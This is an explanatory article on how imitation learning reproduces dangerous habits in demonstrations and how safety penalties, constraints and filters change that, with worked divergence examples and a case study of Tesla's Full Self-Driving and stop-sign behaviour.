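# Imitating dangerous demonstrations, and adding a safety reward to prevent it

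## Imitation learning and the idea of a separate safety term

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy someone who can already do it. A person steers a car, or guides a robot arm through clearing a table, while sensors record the run. A training procedure then adjusts a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, until its behaviour resembles the recordings. Researchers were teaching a van to follow roads this way by about 1990, and the method is now common for robots that handle objects.

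Imitation learning trains a system to act like a human demonstrator, so the system also learns the demonstrator's mistakes. If the demonstrator did something dangerous, an objective that measures only resemblance rewards the system for doing it too. One remedy is to add a separate term for safety to the training objective.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose a household robot learns to lay a table from recorded demonstrations by a person. The person is quick and reliable, but carries the kitchen knife to the table blade-first, at hip height, past anyone else in the room, though nobody is hurt during the recordings.

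A *situation* (a "state" in the technical literature) is everything that matters at one moment, such as where the gripper is, which way the blade points, and where people are standing. An *action* is the movement command the robot issues next. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each situation. A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert doing the task, stored as situations and the actions taken in them. The "expert" is whoever supplies the recordings, and does not necessarily behave well. The knife runs are *dangerous demonstrations*, even though the knife reached the table every time.

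Training can also use two kinds of number, a *reward* and a *cost*. The reward is high when things go the way the designer wants. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error that changes the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The cost is high when a situation or action is dangerous and zero when it is safe. In the kitchen, the reward might be high when cutlery is in the right place, and the cost might be high when the blade points at somebody nearby.

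Imitation is useful because a full reward is hard to write. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, describe the effort and repeated revision needed to specify a reward as a major obstacle to reinforcement learning. To reward a robot for setting the table, the designer would have to put numbers on where the fork goes, how hard to grip a glass, how slow is too slow and what to do about a chair in the way. The robot is free to ignore anything the designer forgets. Demonstrations avoid this problem and also spare the robot a long search. Without them, a robot rewarded only for a finished table has to produce one by chance before it can learn anything from the reward.

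### Three ways to imitate

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest method. It trains the policy to predict which action the expert took in each recorded situation. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded situation-action pairs, which raises the probability of the expert's actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) notes that cloning needs only recorded data and no interaction with an environment, so the robot does not have to move during training. The drawback is that cloning fits each moment separately, without accounting for where an action leads.

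*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour looks optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. In the version that Ho and Ermon build on, an outer search looks for a function that scores the expert well and other policies badly, while an inner search finds the policy that does best under the current candidate function. They write this function as a "cost" to be minimised, which is a reward with the sign flipped and has nothing to do with danger. Each inner search is a full round of reinforcement learning, so the policy needs an environment or a simulator to practise in, and many of the algorithms need a great deal of computation.

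Ho and Ermon define the target as a function under which the expert is *uniquely* optimal. Taken literally, this means that the reward inferred in the kitchen example has to favour the dangerous behaviour of carrying the knife blade-first. A reward that was indifferent to the blade would not qualify, because carrying the knife handle-first would score just as well.

*Adversarial imitation learning* trains the policy without first fixing a reward. It also trains a second network, the *discriminator*, which takes a situation and an action and outputs the probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the robot. The policy receives reward for pairs that the discriminator rates as likely to be the expert's. GAIL, the best-known version and the subject of Ho and Ermon's paper, repeats three steps. The current policy runs in the environment to produce new data, the discriminator is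 updated on that data and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a small step towards behaviour that the discriminator scores higher. Capping the size of the step keeps noisy estimates from changing the policy too much.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by training one network to fool another. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) spells out the correspondence: what takes the place of the real images is the expert's *occupancy measure*, meaning how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action, with later steps discounted. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) defines it in a form equivalent to

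$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\right],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that a robot following policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit at step 100 counts for about 37% of a visit at the start. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only makes the values add up to one.

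With equal amounts of data from the expert and the robot, the best possible discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$ for each pair, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are how often the expert and the robot visit it. The formula doesn't include how dangerous the pair is. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the robot does, the output is 0.75, and the robot gains by going there more. Once the two frequencies agree everywhere, the output is 0.5 everywhere, and the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart better than chance.

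Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a humanoid body, using short demonstrations of about fifty situation-action pairs each. On a scale where a random policy scores zero and the expert scores 100%, cloning never got past 60% on the humanoid, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. On a simulated reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's own scoring rule, so the scores measure how well a method copies an expert trained to do well on the task, not what happens when the expert has a bad habit.

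GAIL also needed a great deal of practice, about as much as it had taken to train the experts by reinforcement learning. This matters for a robot holding a knife, because its early attempts will be clumsy and are best made in a simulator. Rafailov and colleagues reduced the practice needed by training a predictive model of the environment and letting the policy rehearse inside the model. Their method still collects some experience in the environment itself to keep the model accurate.

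### Copied danger and drift

An imitator can do something dangerous for two different reasons, which are easy to confuse because the accident may look the same either way.

The knife is a case of copied danger. The expert did something dangerous in the recordings, and the robot reproduces it because training worked. Much of the theory rules out this problem by assumption. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, explicitly assume that the expert is optimal under the unknown reward, and an optimal expert has no habits that anyone would want to remove.

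Now suppose the person had always carried the knife handle-first. The robot picks it up with its grip a centimetre off, and the knife hangs at an angle that no recording shows. The policy's output at that angle is close to a guess. The guess may lead to an even less familiar situation, and a few steps later the blade may be swinging towards someone, although nobody demonstrated that. This drift, in which the imitator's small errors carry it into situations that no demonstration covers, is called *covariate shift*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account. One mistake can put the learner in front of observations completely unlike the expert's, and the errors compound from there.

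The classic example is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a modified Chevrolet van. The first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads, although people often describe ALVINN as having learned from a human driver. In 1988, Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* that he had trained it on 1,200 of these pictures, for which the correct steering direction was known, and that it then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He was already considering training the network on a real driver, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to see how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

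The later version did learn from a person. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes how someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network received 30 by 32 pixel camera images and, as the right answer, the driver's steering direction. About five minutes of driving was enough. Because the driver kept to the centre of the road, the recordings contained no examples of steering back after drifting off-centre, and a better driver would only have made this problem worse. Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be off-centre, and corrected the steering direction to match. With these extra examples, the network drove stretches of road that were not in its training data at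 up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau recalls that he first considered correcting drift by having the driver swerve on purpose, so that the recordings would show the van returning to the centre. He dropped the idea because these demonstrations would also teach the network to leave the road, unless someone switched learning off during the outward half of each swerve, and because swerving in traffic is dangerous.

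A milder form of driver error also occurred in ALVINN's training. The network trained on a rolling set of 200 images, and each cycle replaced fifteen of them: the ten on which the network's error was lowest and five chosen at random. The random replacements were meant to remove images recorded when the driver had briefly steered wrong. The network could not fit those images, so they would never have been among the ten, and over time they would have filled the set. Random replacement works against occasional mistakes but would not work against a bad habit, because a habit recurs in the same situations, is easy to fit, and comes back with every new batch of driving.

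An imitator can also reach unfamiliar situations without making an error. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes training the ALVINN network to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. ALVINN drove well in the direction it was trained in, but swerved from one side of the road to the other when driving the opposite way. It had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left.

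The remedies for drift mostly don't stop the robot from copying dangerous behaviour. In DAgger, the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) says the main advantage is that the expert teaches the learner to recover from past mistakes. In the kitchen, the person would correct the robot's grip but, when asked how to proceed, would still point the blade forward. Adversarial imitation also counters drift, because the discriminator can tell the robot from the demonstrator when the robot gets into odd situations. But it could also recognise a robot that turned the knife around, since nobody in the demonstrations did that, and the robot would lose reward for it. Deleting the dangerous recordings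 does not help much either. It removes the habit from the data but leaves fewer situations covered, which can make drift worse.

### Where safety can enter

A designer who wants the robot to lay the table without copying the habit can change the training objective or intervene while the robot is running. A *safety term* is any part of the objective, other than the imitation part, that lowers cost. It comes in two forms.

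A *safety reward* subtracts a penalty for danger, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the imitation reward. The robot gains reward for resembling the person and loses reward for every moment the blade points at somebody. The designer picks the weight in advance, and it determines how much resemblance the robot will give up to avoid a given amount of danger.

A *safety constraint* limits the expected amount of danger, for example to one second of pointing the blade towards a person per hundred trips. The goal is then to find the policy most like the expert's among those that stay within the limit. The designer chooses how much danger to allow instead of how heavily to penalize it.

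A *safety filter* checks actions as the robot runs and replaces dangerous ones with safe ones before the robot executes them, without changing the training objective. Pomerleau used an early, similar method in ALVINN. He combined the road-following network with a second network that used a laser rangefinder to detect obstacles, and a simple rule gave the second network control of the steering whenever it output a sharp turn.

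All of these need someone to specify what counts as dangerous, but that takes less work than writing a reward for the whole task, which is the problem that made imitation attractive. The demonstrations already contain the information about forks, glasses and chairs, so the cost only has to cover the dangers that the designer can name and the sensors can detect. For the knife, it might be 1 whenever the blade points within thirty degrees of a person less than a metre and a half away, and 0 otherwise. This cost would be useless as the whole objective, because the robot could satisfy it by leaving the knife on the counter. Added to an imitation objective, it may be enough to remove one habit and keep the rest of the skill.

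Such a cost also applies whether the robot copied the dangerous movement or drifted into it. But it can penalize drift during training only if the robot visits the unfamiliar situations, in practice or in a simulator, and plain cloning never does this. A partial cost also leaves out some dangers. If the same person carries hot pans over a toddler's head and the cost doesn't cover that, the robot will copy it without penalty. A designer can plausibly write down what matters for one kitchen with one known habit, but this is much less plausible for recordings from thousands of people, most of whom nobody has watched closely.

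## Why a faithful imitator copies danger, and what a penalty changes

A penalty on dangerous behaviour works against the part of the objective that rewards resemblance to the expert. How much of a bad habit survives depends on the size of the penalty, how often the expert showed the habit, and how the imitation method measures resemblance. A toy example with a single decision shows all three effects, with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

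### Imitation as closing a gap

Rafailov and colleagues write imitation as one minimisation problem:

$$\min_\pi\; D(\rho_\pi, \rho_E)$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the robot and the expert, and $D$ is a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. The divergence is zero only if the robot's policy visits every situation-action pair as often as the expert does, including the dangerous pairs.

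Imitation methods differ in which divergence they minimise. Most of them build on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

which averages the log of the ratio between two probabilities over the things that $P$ does. The order matters. KL(expert, agent) averages over the expert's behaviour, so it is large when the agent neglects something the expert does often. KL(agent, expert) averages over the agent's behaviour, so it is large when the agent often does something the expert rarely does.

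*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) sorts the common methods by the divergence they minimise. Behavioural cloning minimises KL(expert, agent), but it compares only actions, and only in situations the expert visited. AIRL, a close relative of GAIL, minimises KL(agent, expert) over whole occupancy measures. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

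They asked why the adversarial methods beat cloning so clearly when both recover the expert's policy exactly at their optimum. The cause could have been the direction of the KL divergence, or the fact that adversarial methods match situations as well as actions. To separate the two, they built a variant of AIRL that minimises KL(expert, agent), the direction cloning uses, but over occupancy measures. They tested it on four simulated walking, running and hopping bodies. On the "cheetah" with four demonstrations, cloning scored about −60, AIRL about 8,000 and the new variant about 7,900. Matching situations explained the gap, and the direction made little difference. The direction does matter a good deal once the objective includes a penalty.

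### A performance guarantee that also holds for cost

Rafailov and colleagues justify the minimisation with a bound. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy can expect, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward available in one step. Then

$$\left|J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; D_{TV}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E).$$

$D_{TV}$ is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It equals the share of visits that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The result follows because $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ is the average reward over the pairs that the policy visits. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, moving a share $\delta$ of the visits changes that average by at most $\delta R_{\max}$.

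The paper uses the bound as an argument for imitation: since it assumes an optimal expert, a policy close to the expert is close to the best. The proof itself never uses that assumption, though, and needs nothing from the reward except its range. Any cost between 0 and some maximum $C_{\max}$ will do just as well:

$$\left|J_c(\pi_E) - J_c(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; D_{TV}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E).$$

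Because the knife cost is either 0 or 1, multiplying both sides of the bound by $1-\gamma$ limits how much the robot's discounted share of time in danger can differ from the person's. If the person points the blade at someone 10% of the time and the total variation distance is 0.02, the robot does so between 8% and 12% of the time. As the imitation improves, that range narrows toward 10%.

Faithful imitation would guarantee safety if the expert were careful, but with a careless expert it guarantees danger, because a robot that never points the blade at anyone must differ from this expert's behavior by at least 0.10. More data or computing power doesn't change that minimum. A designer who wants the robot to drop the habit has to accept some imitation error, and a safety term lets the designer choose where that error occurs.

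The same paper extends the bound to a policy that rehearses inside a learned model of the environment. The distance then compares the expert with the robot's behaviour inside the model, and the bound gains an extra term, $\alpha R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\alpha$ limits how wrong the model can be about any single step. The same applies to cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, these small errors could add up, in the worst case, to a further ten-percentage-point difference between the robot's share of time in danger in rehearsal and in reality.

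### One decision, two actions

Suppose the person in the kitchen now carries the knife blade-first in 30% of the demonstrations and handle-first in the other 70%. The robot decides only which way to hold the knife. Blade-first has cost 1 and handle-first has cost 0. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot chooses blade-first.

Without a penalty, every divergence mentioned so far is zero at $x = 0.3$ and positive everywhere else. The robot therefore carries the knife blade-first 30% of the time, and its expected cost is 0.3, the same as the person's. More demonstrations would only make its estimate of that 30% more precise.

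Inverse reinforcement learning reaches the same result by first inferring rewards from the demonstrations. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) describes the modern version, which adds a bonus for *entropy*, rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied. With the bonus at weight 1 and only one decision to make, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. We can then calculate the inferred rewards from how often each action appears in the demonstrations, which makes blade-first worth $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$ relative to handle-first.

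The inferred goal treats pointing a knife at people as only slightly worse than the alternative, like taking a longer route to the table. If the person had done it in 90% of the demonstrations, the difference would be $\ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.2$, and the inferred goal would be mainly to carry the knife blade-first. The method can't distinguish someone who wants the blade to point forward from someone who has never thought about it, because both produce the same recordings.

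### Adding a fixed penalty

Now add $w$ times the expected cost to the divergence. With KL(agent, expert), the robot minimises

$$x\ln\frac{x}{0.3} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{0.7} + w\,x.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln(x/0.3) - \ln((1-x)/0.7) + w = 0$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\; e^{-w}.$$

The left side is the robot's odds of blade-first against handle-first. The expert's odds are 0.429. With $w = 2$, multiplying the expert's odds by $e^{-2} = 0.135$ gives the robot odds of 0.058, so $x = 0.058/1.058$, or 5.5%. With $w = 4$, the robot's odds fall to 0.00785 and $x$ to 0.8%.

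For any number of actions, the agent's probabilities are proportional to the expert's times $e^{-w \times \text{cost}}$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the standard proof for a policy that collects reward while staying close to a reference policy. The whole objective, including the penalty, equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the agent and this reweighted distribution, so the objective is smallest when the two are identical.

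A weight of 2 therefore divides the odds of danger by 7.4, whatever the starting odds. If the expert is dangerous 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9 to 1.22, so $x = 1.22/2.22$, or 55%. The inferred reward gives the same answer. Blade-first was worth 2.2 more than handle-first, and after the penalty of 2 it is still worth 0.2 more.

This makes it hard to choose $w$ in advance, since a penalty that nearly eliminates an occasional lapse can leave the imitator of a habitually dangerous expert acting dangerously most of the time. Reducing dangerous behavior to 1% takes a weight of 3.7 with the first expert and 6.8 with the second. Some methods adjust the weight during training, but a designer who fixes it needs to know roughly how often the expert was dangerous.

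### The same weights with cloning's divergence

With KL(expert, agent), the robot minimises

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{x} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{1-x} + w\,x.$$

The derivative is zero when $-0.3/x + 0.7/(1-x) + w = 0$. Multiplying through by $x(1-x)$ gives the quadratic $w x^2 - (1+w)x + 0.3 = 0$, and the root between 0 and 1 is

$$x = \frac{(1+w) - \sqrt{(1+w)^2 - 1.2\,w}}{2w}.$$

With $w = 2$, this is $(3 - \sqrt{6.6})/4$, or 10.8%. With $w = 4$, it is $(5 - \sqrt{20.2})/8$, or 6.3%. Doubling the weight reduces the danger by less than half here, whereas it cut the danger by a factor of seven under KL(agent, expert). To reach 1%, the designer would need a weight of about 29.

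*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy under both divergences for any number of actions, which helps explain why they respond differently to a penalty. With KL(agent, expert), an action's probability shrinks exponentially as its penalty grows. With KL(expert, agent), the agent's probability is the expert's divided by a number that grows linearly with the penalty. Dividing a probability by 10 or 20 reduces it far less than multiplying it by $e^{-10}$ or $e^{-20}$.

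We can also measure how much less the agent would resemble the expert if it gave up the habit altogether. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that KL(expert, agent) is infinite if the agent never does something that the expert sometimes does. KL(agent, expert) has no such explicit penalty. In the kitchen, a robot that always carries the knife handle-first has a KL(agent, expert) of only $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.36$.

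| Expert dangerous | Weight $w$ | Agent dangerous, KL(agent, expert) | Agent dangerous, KL(expert, agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 2 | 5.5% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 2 | 55% | 41% |
| 90% | 4 | 14% | 22% |
| 100% | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 4 | 100% | 25% |

Ke and colleagues recommend KL(agent, expert) partly on safety grounds, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes the same preference as common. Ke and colleagues' argument is about experts who have several good ways of doing a task. If a driver sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right, a simple policy trained with KL(expert, agent) tends to cover both options and everything in between, so it drives into the tree. A policy trained with KL(agent, expert) settles on one side. This is a good reason to prefer KL(agent,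 expert) when all the demonstrations are safe, but it doesn't apply to dangerous ones, as the row for the 90% expert at a weight of 2 shows.

The bottom rows are the most worrying, because they describe the original kitchen example, where the person *always* carried the knife blade-first. With KL(agent, expert), giving handle-first any probability makes the divergence infinite, because the expert never did it, so no penalty is large enough. In practice the divergence is large rather than infinite, because a trained network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero. If the model of the expert gave handle-first a probability of 0.1%, a weight of 7 would bring blade-first down to 48%. With cloning's divergence, any weight above 1 reduces the probability of blade-first to $x = 1/w$.

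### How the discriminator works against the penalty

Adversarial methods don't compute a divergence directly and instead take their reward from the discriminator. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that in AIRL, with the best possible discriminator, the imitation reward for a pair is

$$\ln\frac{\text{expert's probability}}{\text{agent's probability}}.$$

The agent's own probability is in the denominator, so the reward changes as the agent does. Suppose the robot starts by choosing blade-first 30% of the time, as the expert does. Both actions earn an imitation reward of $\ln 1 = 0$, so a penalty of 2 makes blade-first the worse choice and the robot does it less. By the time blade-first is down to 15%, the discriminator has learned that choosing it too rarely distinguishes the robot from the expert. Blade-first therefore earns $\ln(0.3/0.15) = 0.69$, while handle-first, which the robot now does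 more often than the expert, earns $\ln(0.7/0.85) = -0.19$.

The imitation reward is now 0.89 higher for dangerous behaviour than for safe behaviour. This advantage is still smaller than the penalty, so training keeps reducing the dangerous behaviour. When the robot points the knife at people 5.5% of the time, the imitation reward is 1.70 for doing so and −0.30 for not doing so. The advantage is then exactly 2, and the penalty cancels it. If the rate fell to 1%, the advantage would be 3.7 and the robot would gain by pointing the knife at people more often. Training therefore settles at 5.5%, which matches the formula. With a penalty of 4, it settles at 0.8%, where the advantage is 4.

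The strength of this counter-pressure depends on how the discriminator's output becomes a reward, which varies between implementations and can be changed in one line of code. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate that a pair came from the expert. In the objective that Rafailov and colleagues start from, the policy maximises $-\ln(1-D)$, which grows without limit as the dangerous act becomes rare. With a penalty of 2, the balance would be at about 2.6% dangerous acts. Their practical algorithm uses $\ln D$ instead. Ghasemipour and colleagues also use $\ln D$ in their description of GAIL, and observe that this reward only discourages the policy from doing something more often than the expert. Because $\ln D$ is never above zero, the dangerous act's reward advantage over the safe one is limited to $\ln(1.7/0.7) = 0.89$ for the 30% expert and 2.4 for the 90% expert. A penalty above that limit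 removes the habit completely, at least in this example and without the entropy bonus that GAIL sometimes adds.

### What a fixed weight can and cannot do

With either KL divergence, the danger shrinks steadily as the weight grows but never reaches zero at any finite weight. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a language model that is rewarded for correct answers while staying close to an imperfect reference model. Replacing "correct" with "safe" and the reference model with the expert gives the kitchen problem, and the paper's formulas produce the same percentages. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result, that under KL(agent, expert) every action with nonzero probability in the reference policy also has nonzero probability in the optimal policy. It presents this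 as an advantage because it stops training from collapsing onto a few behaviours, but it also means that the optimal policy still takes any dangerous action in the reference policy with some probability.

Even a small remaining risk may matter a lot when the robot repeats a task. If it fetches a knife twenty times and decides independently each time, a 5.5% chance per trip of carrying the knife blade-first gives a 68% chance of doing so at least once. At 0.8% per trip, that chance is about 15%.

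A penalty with a simple cost of 0 or 1 changes little besides the dangerous behavior. The language-model proof also shows that the optimal policy divides its probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. For the robot, this means that if the person held the handle in three different safe ways, the penalty would make all three more common without changing their relative frequencies.

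The same work proposes removing the remainder by applying the divergence only to the correct answers. The total share of wrong answers then no longer counts towards resemblance, and in theory any positive weight drives that share to zero. In the paper's experiments with three small language models, trained first on mathematics and then on chat, this version had the best combined score each time, although ordinary KL(expert, agent) was within five points. In the kitchen example, it would mean imitating the person only on the trips with the handle forward. Someone would have to label the trips, and if none had the handle forward, there would be nothing to imitate.

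A constraint is stricter than a penalty. *DexDICE* (2026) relates its method to imitation under a constraint that caps a nonnegative cost at zero. A policy that satisfies this constraint retains no dangerous behavior, because even a small amount would exceed the cap.

The two-action model leaves out most of what makes real tasks hard. It has only one decision, so the robot's choice doesn't affect any later step. When a robot lays a real table, turning the knife round changes how it has to reach, let go and hand things over, and the demonstrations may contain few or no examples of these movements. The penalty can then stop the robot from copying a dangerous act but cause it to drift away from what was demonstrated. The model also assumes that every dangerous act will be detected and penalised, which is a separate difficulty on a physical robot.

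It also assumes a perfect discriminator. Barde and colleagues note that in practice nobody trains the discriminator to convergence, because gradient-based training can't be expected to find the best one. Training therefore hovers around the 5.5% balance. As the dangerous act becomes rarer, the discriminator gets fewer examples of it from the robot, so its estimates are probably worst when the remaining danger is smallest.

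The robot in the example can choose blade-first with any probability, and it draws its action at random each time. Many policies are less flexible, like the one that drove into the tree, and many robots always take the most probable action. In these cases, a gradual change in the penalty's weight can cause a sudden change in behaviour. With the 90% expert and KL(agent, expert), a robot that always takes the most probable action would carry the knife blade-first on every trip at a weight of 2, and on none at a weight of 2.3.

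## Tesla's driving system and the habits of human drivers

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In *Article 39*, a document supporting its request for exemptions from European rules, Tesla reports that owners have driven more than 10.5 billion kilometres with FSD on. It also describes the core of the system as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", a description no other maker of such a widely used system gives.

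When a Tesla rolls through a stop sign or speeds past a school, as people do, it is hard to tell whether it learned to do so by imitation. Older versions of FSD, which ran on hand-written driving rules, committed some of the same violations, and the details that would distinguish a copied habit from a misread traffic light are mostly confidential.

### From written rules to recorded driving

For years, Tesla's engineers wrote the rules of driving by hand. The software identified lane markings, traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles in the camera images, then applied rules such as stopping at a red light or keeping out of oncoming traffic. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of code, according to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023). He said version 12 had almost none of it.

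Isaacson (2023) writes in *AI for cars*, an excerpt from his biography of Musk, that the new version of Tesla's driving system taught itself to drive from video of people driving. The details are in his chapter *Cars that learn from humans*, available as a copy on a Tesla owners' forum, which is weaker evidence than the printed book. In December 2022, Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the Autopilot team, told Musk about a "neural network path planner" that chose the car's path based partly on millions of examples of what drivers had done. The planner then worked alongside the rules. By April 2023 the team had a test car with only a minimum of rules left, and Musk rode in it around Palo Alto for 25 minutes. The engineers had found that the network worked poorly until they trained it on at least a million video clips.

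Four months later, Musk livestreamed a drive using version 12 of the system. He said the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, slowing for speed bumps or giving cyclists room. The system sounds like behavioural cloning, though neither Isaacson nor Kothari gives the training objective.

Shroff said the network would not drive only as well as the average person, because the team trained it only on clips in which the driver had handled the situation well. Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

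Musk also chose the team's measure of progress, the number of miles FSD travelled before a person intervened. The engineers displayed it on 85-inch screens in their workspace. But people intervene only when they dislike what the car is doing. If a driver also rolls through stop signs, the car can do it without lowering the score. On the April test drive, Musk never touched the wheel, but he tapped the accelerator a couple of times when he found the car too cautious, for instance when it yielded too much at a four-way stop.

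### Stop signs, programmed and learned

Tesla's cars also rolled through stop signs before version 12, but for a different reason. In early 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars because FSD could pass without halting through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2022).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists seven conditions for the behaviour. The driver had to have enabled it in the FSD settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with good visibility, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no pedestrians or cyclists.

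Engineers programmed the rolling stop, so it is not a case of imitation learning, though they may have had ordinary drivers in mind. A network that had learned the habit from recordings wouldn't come with a separate setting for it and a cut-off at 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, the letter to owners, calls it a "software functionality", and Motor Authority adds that drivers had to select a mode named "Assertive". Hill (2022) dates the feature to a software release in October 2020 and Motor Authority dates it to October 2021, but both dates are well before version 12.

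Musk insisted that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla wrote in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that it knew of no crashes or injuries, but it accepted that not stopping could increase the risk of a collision. Tesla met with NHTSA twice that January, according to Consumer Reports, and then issued the recall and disabled the feature with a software update.

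The livestream of August 2023 more likely shows a rolling stop learned from human drivers. Kothari describes the car slowing at a stop sign, then crossing the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team and was in the car, said Tesla's analysis of its data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

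The 0.5% is a company figure that Elluswamy gave in conversation, without defining a stop or saying which junctions Tesla counted. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a system that imitated these drivers would still hardly ever stop. This case is the strongest public evidence that FSD has copied dangerous driving, because Tesla staff reported that the habit was in the data and took extra training to suppress, and the car showed it anyway. But the evidence of the car's behavior comes from a blurry stream of one drive in unreleased software, and the car may have misjudged where the line was.

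The two-action example from the kitchen gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would be needed here. If drivers roll through stop signs 99.5% of the time, reducing that to 1% takes a weight of 9.9 under KL(agent, expert), compared with 3.7 for the person who was careless in 30% of the demonstrations. Under the divergence used in cloning, the weight would have to be about 100. Musk didn't explain what "artificially" involved. Tesla could have repeated the rare clips of full stops many times, made new ones in a simulator, or added a penalty, whereas in 2022 it had only needed to switch a feature off.

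Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on. This evidence isn't enough to count the crash as an example of imitation. The record doesn't show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, and the car may have driven past the sign because it never detected it.

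### Red lights and opposing lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles and is a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which the agency looks into whether there may be a safety defect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports. Of these, 44 are complaints to the agency, and the rest are media reports or crash reports that manufacturers have to file. The reports include 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. NHTSA has not found a defect, and many of the details are drivers' allegations.

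The largest groups concern red lights and the wrong side of the road. In 18 complaints and one media report, people alleged that FSD did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or got the colour of the signal wrong. Six crash reports describe a Tesla entering a junction against a red light and hitting other vehicles, with injuries in four of the crashes. In another 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports, FSD allegedly entered opposing lanes around a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. In a smaller group, cars allegedly went straight on from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes marked for going straight. Some reports fall into more than one group.

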